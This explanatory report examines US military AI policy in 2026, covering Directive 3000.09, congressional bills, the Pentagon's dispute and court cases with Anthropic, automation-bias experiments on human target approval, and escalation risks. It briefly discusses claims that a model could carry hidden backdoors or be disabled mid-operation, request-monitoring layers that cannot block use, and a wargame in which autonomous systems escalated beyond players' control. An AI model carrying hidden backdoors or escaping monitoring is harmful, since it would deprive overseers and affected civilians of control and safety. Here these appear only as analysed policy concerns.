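Experts disagreed about how much to worry. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's former head, said that 90 days was enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping rewrite. He said the directive's 2023 text could use an update on AI because it came out shortly after ChatGPT's release. "Speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen," he added. Horowitz saw more continuity than change in Trump's memorandum and said the Pentagon had already announced plans to update the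 directive. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, was less confident. He wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with six questions, including how the new rules would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by the recommendations of targeting software. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into harming civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would restrict American use of its bases or airspace. The directive's critics seldom mention this risk, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed it. He requested answers by 26 June. The scenario is hypothetical, but it gives commanders a military reason to want thorough testing, in addition to the ethical ones.

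Wood and Hamilton propose speeding up reviews, without weakening them, by having military lawyers and operational advisers work inside defence companies while a weapon is still in development. Engineers could then fix problems before building further versions on top of them. Companies would not have to take the advice. This arrangement might shorten the final review by producing better evidence earlier, but officials would still need to conduct that review because a company has an interest in seeing its weapon approved.

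### A change in targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance military staff follow when they choose and attack targets. Life.ru, a Russian news site, says Bloomberg examined the internal documents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, summarizes some of the contents in Chinese in *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026). According to this summary, humans initiate actions under the present rules, but the doctrine raises the possibility of moving to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control. The summary adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI might require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems.

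A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the revision followed a comprehensive, multi-year study. The reported wording describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon, so headlines about the Pentagon handing target selection to AI overstate the change. But the change makes the directive's gap more important. If AI in a headquarters began to initiate attacks while a human supervised, the Pentagon would have to decide whether the "weapon system" was the software, the weapons it commanded or the whole network. Just Security raises the same question about AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and calls for the update to answer it.

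### What Congress has done

Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress has mostly responded by demanding information. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must describe the weapon or technology, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Congress also added legal reviews to what the Pentagon must report about approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

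The notice can arrive a month after the waiver, by which time troops may already have used the weapon, and this section gives Congress no power to block the waiver. The Pentagon could also let more weapons skip review without a waiver by widening the exemptions. But it would have to change the directive, and the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the committees of any change within 30 days. The two laws make it harder for officials to loosen the reviews without anyone in Congress knowing.

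The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it reported on 16 June 2026. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, or to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress.

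The clause on planning attacks matters most for software like Maven, because it would extend the directive's central standard beyond weapons to the use of AI in planning, where targeting software is mostly used. But the senators did not define "appropriate" either, so the Pentagon could argue that a commander's quick approval was enough.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who wrote some of the provisions, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Horowitz also thought it could be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that any policy on AI might be out of date within six months. His warning applies more to technical rules, such as test methods, than to a requirement that people decide on the use of force. Congress could put that requirement in law and leave the methods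 to a directive that the Pentagon revises every year.

Negotiators for the two chambers released a combined bill on 8 December 2026. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships, standards for autonomous defences against small drones, and a faster route for testing some weapons. When the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced the release, it did not say which of its AI provisions the negotiators had kept, and they could have dropped or rewritten any of them. As of 8 December, neither chamber had passed the combined bill and the president had not signed it, so the committee's limits on AI were not in force.

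## Can AI companies limit what the military does with their models?

AI companies can refuse to sell to the military or write limits on military use into their contracts. But since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to buy only models that come without such limits, and it has tried to shut out Anthropic, which insisted on two such limits. The most capable language models are commercial products, and their makers require customers to accept a usage policy that lists prohibited uses, whereas a missile manufacturer normally has no say in where its missiles go. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the government cannot build better models than these companies, so it tries to control the terms on which it buys them.

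### The 2025 contracts and "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the conditions Anthropic set for military use of its model, Claude. Lin wrote the order in a lawsuit that Anthropic later brought. Military users had fewer restrictions than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these terms without calling them a security risk, and it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after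 18 months of vetting.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits, so it had to trust the Pentagon to keep to the contract. It could not see what military staff asked Claude to do. The government version included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this general policy in his January 2026 Department of War memo, which requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The memo gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

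The wording "any lawful use" restricts the Pentagon only as far as the law does. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy and permits autonomous weapons with senior approval, so the wording allows most of them. The law limits surveillance of Americans more tightly, but Anthropic argued that legislators had not written it with AI in mind.

### The break with Anthropic

Starting in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that it might collect more about Americans than its user intended when used for surveillance. Anthropic also said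 that dropping these limits would betray its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without limits. Lin pointed out in her order that these threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

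Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, which labeled Anthropic a security risk, and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. When the war with Iran began the next day, Claude was still part of the Maven Smart System, so the Pentagon continued to use it in combat.

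Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors". The evidence before Lin did not support these claims. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it. To update it, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but argued that it could not trust the company.

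Michael had a better argument about who would approve exceptions. He said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack could reasonably see it as a veto. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an earlier operation, though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

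The talks continued after Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the label had never before been applied to an American company. By then, government lawyers had retreated from Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. They told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm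 Wiley.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

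The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, took the opposite view of the other designation. On 8 April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

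The three judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The second law covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, for good or bad reasons. Anthropic's motives therefore did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was concerned with deceptive acts of subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If the ruling stands, a company that openly negotiates limits on its product could face the same exclusion as a foreign saboteur.

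On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel overlooked clear evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided on the request as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it also reverses this ruling, Anthropic's victory in California will not end its exclusion, because the designation upheld in Washington rests on a separate law.

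### The suppliers that replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He would be right if the layer only records requests, since that restricts military users very little, but a layer that can block requests may restrict them more directly than Anthropic's contract did.

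The other suppliers' terms are less clear. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Their contracts presumably contain the "any lawful use" wording, since Hegseth's memo requires it.

Michael told reporters that by 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to finish that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. He had an obvious interest in presenting the change as a success, and he gave no test results.

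The government did not stop using Anthropic's models altogether. In April, Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had begun using Mythos.

### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not a company's chief executive. The military also needs to know that its tools will work in a war. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, staff would have to check which model they could use for each task, perhaps with little time. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, arguing that Lin gave too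 little weight to the uncertainty such limits create. Lawfare also thought some of the government's concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier were legitimate.

Yet the Pentagon said it did not want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the two limits would have barely restricted the military at the time. The Pentagon was defending its right to decide for itself and to change its mind later.

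Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails. If a company warns that its model cannot reliably select targets, the military would be unwise to ignore it. But tests can settle whether a model is reliable enough, and the limit on selecting targets should end once a model passes them. The objection to mass surveillance is harder to settle by testing, because a more accurate model could make such surveillance more effective. That objection rests on law and values, which elected officials have a stronger claim to decide, although the limit is meant to restrain those same officials.

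Lin and Thayer agree that a company may decline the government's business. When Google did so with Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers. It could have done the same with Anthropic, especially since Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The Pentagon's need for a dependable supply is a good reason to replace a company whose terms it dislikes, but not to bar contractors from unrelated business with that company, which is probably why government lawyers gave up that part of the ban.

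### What Memorandum 11 requires of suppliers

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into a rule for all national security agencies. The memorandum requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A company also cannot make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

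According to Lin, Anthropic could not do any of these things to the models it had already installed on military systems. The rule matters more for models that run on a company's own servers, where the company could cut off access.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They can do this "for default", meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or "for convenience", which requires no fault. The order also covers subcontractors, so it can apply to a model inside another company's product, as Claude was inside Palantir's Maven.

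Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to one year for purposes such as urgent operations, testing and sharing intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that such an exception could let the NSA keep using Mythos. Exceptions give agencies time to find a replacement, but they also let the government keep using a model it considers too useful to give up, at least for a year.

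The memorandum does not mention usage policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises contractors, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text is narrower. It forbids the "capability to prevent use", which a company with only a contract clause may not have. The difference hardly matters for the Pentagon, because Hegseth's memo already rules out such clauses.

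### Planning around a few suppliers

Michael told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors. Memorandum 11 requires agencies to buy from several suppliers. In his memo, Hegseth also tells programme managers to build systems from parts that they can replace quickly, without help from the original contractor.

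Even so, moving the classified work took more than six months. A commander who lost a supplier at the start of a war like the one with Iran could not wait that long. The installed model would keep working after the contract ended, but its maker would no longer improve or fix it. To switch during the war, the commander's staff would need a second model that they already knew how to use and that engineers had already tested on the same network. Keeping a second model ready takes money and computing power, and the Pentagon is already short of computing power.

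Having several suppliers also helps the Pentagon less if they all object to the same use. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Neither company has adopted Anthropic's position, but an earlier staff protest led Google to leave Project Maven. Only a few companies make frontier models, so excluding one makes the Pentagon more dependent on the rest.

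## Does human approval keep AI-assisted decisions under control?

Human approval controls an AI-assisted decision only if the person giving it would notice a bad recommendation and reject it. Officials say that a person makes the final decision when AI is used in war, whichever company supplies the model. President Trump told Time magazine in April 2026 that this would always be true of lethal decisions, saying "I wouldn't allow AI to do it," according to Good Morning America.

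### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, can lead people to act on wrong advice or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable than the alternatives.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame the two accidents partly on the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. They also blame the organisation, whose soldiers supervised the batteries but by established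 practice defaulted to the automatic settings.

The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, made the opposite mistake in 1988 when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. Operators need to know when a particular system is likely to be right, because a general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado but would have been bad advice for the crew of the Vincennes.

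### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults use such advice, with about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Each person used features such as wing shape to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look.

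In most rounds, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and the person could switch answers. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI program or a human analyst, whether it had gone through extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The researchers estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate amount 25%, and those with the most 16%. They interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, suggesting that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more have learned its limits. People also switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice.

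Some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. On average, people got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The sample also included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The experiment is good evidence that a little knowledge increases reliance on AI, but it doesn't show how often AI would mislead a trained analyst.

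Kahn and colleagues came closer to that question in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

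The researchers also counted both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The count includes every trial in which someone received correct advice and did not change their answer, and in many of these the person had presumably answered correctly already. Only about half the trials came with correct advice, so the 45% figure would mean that people rejected it about nine times in ten.

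The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that officers in a war would do as well. The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a little course credit, and none of them were tired from approving targets all night. The civilians took the survey in 2022, so people's wider experience with AI since then may explain some of the gap. Nobody tested whether the cadets would miss a danger that the AI had failed to mention.

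The AI in these experiments was also right or wrong at random, whereas a useful targeting system is right most of the time. Its errors are rarer but harder to catch, because someone who has checked 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

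### How much time does a reviewer have?

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If staff had reviewed all of them that day, they would have had to finish one every 86 seconds. Ten reviewers working separately around the clock would each have had 14.4 minutes per target, but that would have taken about 30 people on eight-hour shifts. If the same team had spent the month before the war on the list, a reviewer could have spent more than seven hours on each target.

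The number of strikes therefore doesn't prove that anyone rushed, but it does show that time pressure is greatest at final approval. Commanders can add reviewers, but an officer responsible for approving every strike still has 86 seconds for each, unless the officer delegates or approves targets in batches. A reviewer with fourteen minutes may have time to compare a building's label with a recent photograph, but probably not to order a new photograph or get an answer from the agency that wrote the label.

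The Pentagon presents the time saved as one of Maven's main benefits. Stanley (2026) told Congress that the department had cut the time it takes to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Much of the work no longer needed was probably clerical, such as passing files between offices, but some of those 2,000 people might also have noticed a mistake while handling a file.

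Nobody outside the military knows how many of Maven's nominations are wrong or how many errors reviewers catch. The rates in this table are invented, and only illustrate how the two interact:

| Nominations | Share wrong | Wrong nominations | Share caught in review | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
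| 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 50% | 20 |

A person approves every target in all four cases. When 2% of nominations are wrong, a careful review leaves four bad targets in a thousand and a hasty one leaves ten. In the third row, the program makes half as many errors, but its users have relaxed and let through five bad targets, more than careful reviewers did with the worse program. In the last row, faster software has doubled the list and the review has become hasty, so five times as many bad targets get through as in the first row.

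### Testing the models

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been extensively tested. Testing is a sensible basis for trust, but only if it was real and covered the task at hand.

The Pentagon's operational test office oversees trials of whether equipment works in realistic conditions, with ordinary troops using it and an opponent trying to defeat it. A developer's own test may show that a program recognises most of the vehicles in a set of images, but an operational test can show whether a tired crew notices its mistakes. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would add to the office's duties, making it responsible for ensuring that military AI works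 as expected against adversaries who adapt. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses that testers could use to learn what to look for.

Hegseth's target of delivering new models within 30 days of their public release makes testing harder. Testers can quickly run a fixed set of questions on a new model, but a trial with a targeting staff takes longer because someone has to write a scenario, free up the staff and analyse what they did. The staff may have stopped using the model by the time the results arrive. An analyst who has learned where one model tends to fail may also find that its replacement fails somewhere else. It would make more sense to keep the 30-day target for office work and let testers decide when a new model is ready for targeting.

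Recent models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack the answer, which matters to a reviewer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measured this in October and November 2026. It took the factual questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculated how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

A model can have a high rate on this measure even if most of its answers are correct. A hypothetical model that answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on 60% of the rest would give 12 wrong answers and decline to answer the other eight. The test does not use military questions, and a model that can search intelligence records may do better or worse. But the difference between declining and guessing matters for human approval, because an analyst knows what to check when a model declines to answer, while a wrong guess can look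 just like a correct answer. Developers also still find these models behaving in ways nobody intended.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that a targeting program trained in one setting can produce wrong results with high confidence in another, and that operators cannot reliably spot these errors in real time. If so, good results in Iran would be weak evidence of how a program would perform around Taiwan, and testers would have to repeat much of the testing for each place and enemy.

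### Is accountability enough?

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Pentagon. Oliverio reports that the witnesses had doubts about human approval partly because AI's larger role in finding and recommending targets leaves people less time to intervene.

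The laws of war also call for judgements that are hard to reduce to a number, such as whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually weaken if governments treat a program's probabilities as a substitute for such judgements. Even if a program reported a 90% chance that a building was a command post, an officer would still have to ask who else was inside.

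The Pentagon maintains that people remain accountable. At a Senate hearing, a defence official told Senator Mark Kelly that any commander who deploys such systems must comply with the law of armed conflict, as with any other weapon. According to a transcript from Kelly's office, the senator replied that this law might not be clear on the issue and that Congress should therefore set the rules.

Accountability is valuable because it gives officers a reason to check, but it doesn't give them the means. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from Afghanistan in August 2009 that did not involve AI. Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two of his own men were wounded. He told his commander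 at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, but this came too late to help the wounded men.

Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in close combat, where they have to infer what a stranger intends. His mistake shows that human judgement can fail too, so it is better to compare a person with a good tool to the same person without it.

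### What makes approval meaningful

Reviewers need enough time to check each target, and how much depends on the type of target. A missile launcher about to fire leaves them little time, but a warehouse can wait until the next day. Commanders can take minutes to review a radar that is transmitting and days to review a town building that nobody has examined for years. They can also limit how many targets they approve in a day, or add reviewers when the list grows.

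Reviewers also need information from a source the recommendation did not use. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both. But if both read the same wrong database entry, the second may add nothing. In July 2026, three House members introduced a bill that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The idea is good, but the wording may not catch errors like the one behind the Minab strike. The outdated record in that case was itself a non-AI source, so an officer could have checked a recommendation against it and found that they agreed. A rule requiring a recent source, separate from the one the software used, would be more useful.

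The cadet study suggests that training can help, though it did not isolate what made the difference. Staff probably learn most from practising with the system they will use, including on cases where it fails. They also need to keep the ability to do the task themselves, since someone who has never identified a vehicle without software will struggle to correct the software's mistakes. Liang reports that the Senate committee's bill would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes such skills.

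Finally, reviewers must be able to refuse. A lawyer or analyst who delays a strike needs a commander who will accept the delay, but Hegseth's policy rewards speed. Specialists in civilian harm could support reviewers who object. However, Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the department had begun shutting down its programme for reducing such harm, despite a legal duty to maintain it.

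Commanders could measure how well human approval catches errors. Airport security agencies insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A targeting staff could similarly plant false target nominations among the real ones during exercises and count how many the reviewers reject. The Pentagon could then replace the invented 80% and 50% with a measured rate and see how it changes as the list of nominations gets longer.

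## Could military AI start a war or make one escalate?

Even when careful review keeps a strike from hitting the wrong building, the strike can provoke a bigger response than anyone planned for. Military AI could add to this danger by leaving leaders less time to decide, by reacting to an enemy's machines in ways nobody intended, by confusing a rival about what an attack meant, or by making force seem less risky. Researchers have run experiments on what happens when a country loses an uncrewed aircraft. They know much less about how two large autonomous forces would interact, because no such forces have ever fought.

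### Less time to decide

Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary behind the Third Offset strategy, wanted American forces to operate at "machine speed" so that they could act before an opponent had time to respond. If they can do this, then even in a war without nuclear weapons, the opponent may face the problem Thomas Schelling described, in which the fear of being struck first becomes a reason to strike first.

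Suppose a country has 300 missile launchers on its coast and an enemy that can find and destroy 50 of them a day. When an ambiguous warning arrives, the government can spend a day checking it and lose at most a sixth of its launchers. If AI lets the enemy destroy 200 a day, the country could lose two-thirds of them during the same delay. The government now has a reason to fire first, or to let local officers fire without asking. The enemy can work this out too, so it has a reason to attack even earlier. These numbers are hypothetical, but any country that could lose so much of its force by waiting would face the same pressure.

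Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the related concern that AI could change how states perceive the balance of power and so cause inadvertent escalation. Satellite images can show how many launchers a rival has but not how good its targeting software is, so a nervous government may assume the worst.

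The United States and Israel chose when to begin the war with Iran, so it was not a test of whether fear of a fast, AI-assisted attack makes a government strike first. No public evidence shows that any government has attacked early because it feared a rival's AI.

Horowitz points out that detecting a nuclear launch more quickly could give leaders more time to think, and the same applies to conventional missiles. But commanders in a headquarters that rewards speed may use the extra minutes to strike back sooner. Spreading out the launchers or protecting them with concrete is more dependable, because a government then has less to lose by waiting.

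### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about a "flash war", in which machines on both sides react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. The name comes from the "flash crash" in American financial markets on 6 May 2010.

Investors were already nervous that day about economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. Then one firm used a trading program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the commission that regulates futures. The price of futures on the S&P 500 share index fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* explains that high-frequency traders then rapidly bought and resold the same contracts among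 themselves, which the official report called a "hot potato" effect. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall to individual shares. About 8,000 securities and funds lost as much as 15% within minutes and soon recovered, according to Euromoney's *Securities trading*. It adds that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the industry.

A military clash could begin between two automated systems that both work as designed. Suppose one country programs its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them, and its rival programs an air defence battery to fire at any aircraft that jams its radar. The battery's radar locks on to a drone on a routine patrol, the drone jams the radar, and the battery fires. Each country's engineers had tested their system only against a guess about how the other would behave, because neither country would reveal its rules.

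Comparing war to automated trading exaggerates how fast a war could spread. Programs can pass a contract back and forth many times in a few seconds, whereas a missile battery runs out of ammunition and a ship may need days to reach the fight. The first clash between machines might end in minutes and leave people hours to decide what to do next. The comparison works better for cyber attacks and electronic warfare, where software can attack and respond without waiting for anything physical to move.

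In another respect, the comparison understates the danger. After the crash, regulators tested "circuit breakers", which halt trading in a share whose price moves too quickly, and new procedures for cancelling trades, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. As Scharre wrote in an article listed by CNAS (2018), battlefields have no circuit breakers, and deaths cannot be reversed. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants military leaders to learn from the regulators and build in safeguards. A country could, for example, limit how many shots a swarm may fire before a person renews its permission, but its commanders would worry that the enemy's swarm had no such limit.

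This worry could lead to what Scharre calls an arms race in speed. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Work had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre also said that many American officers are sceptical about taking people out of decisions, and that it could be several decades before war outpaces human control. Warships have had automatic missile defences since at least the 1980s, but crews have seldom used the automatic modes in combat. No known battle has involved opposing machines provoking each other, and the Patriot accidents of 2003 did not either.

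### A wargame with "thinking machines"

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame that is the closest thing to a test of a flash war. Yuna Wong, the lead researcher, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that China had become the dominant power in its region in the game, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

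The fighting escalated until people died, which Wong says "really raised the temperature". The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage, and the researchers concluded that the autonomous systems' speed had led to inadvertent escalation.

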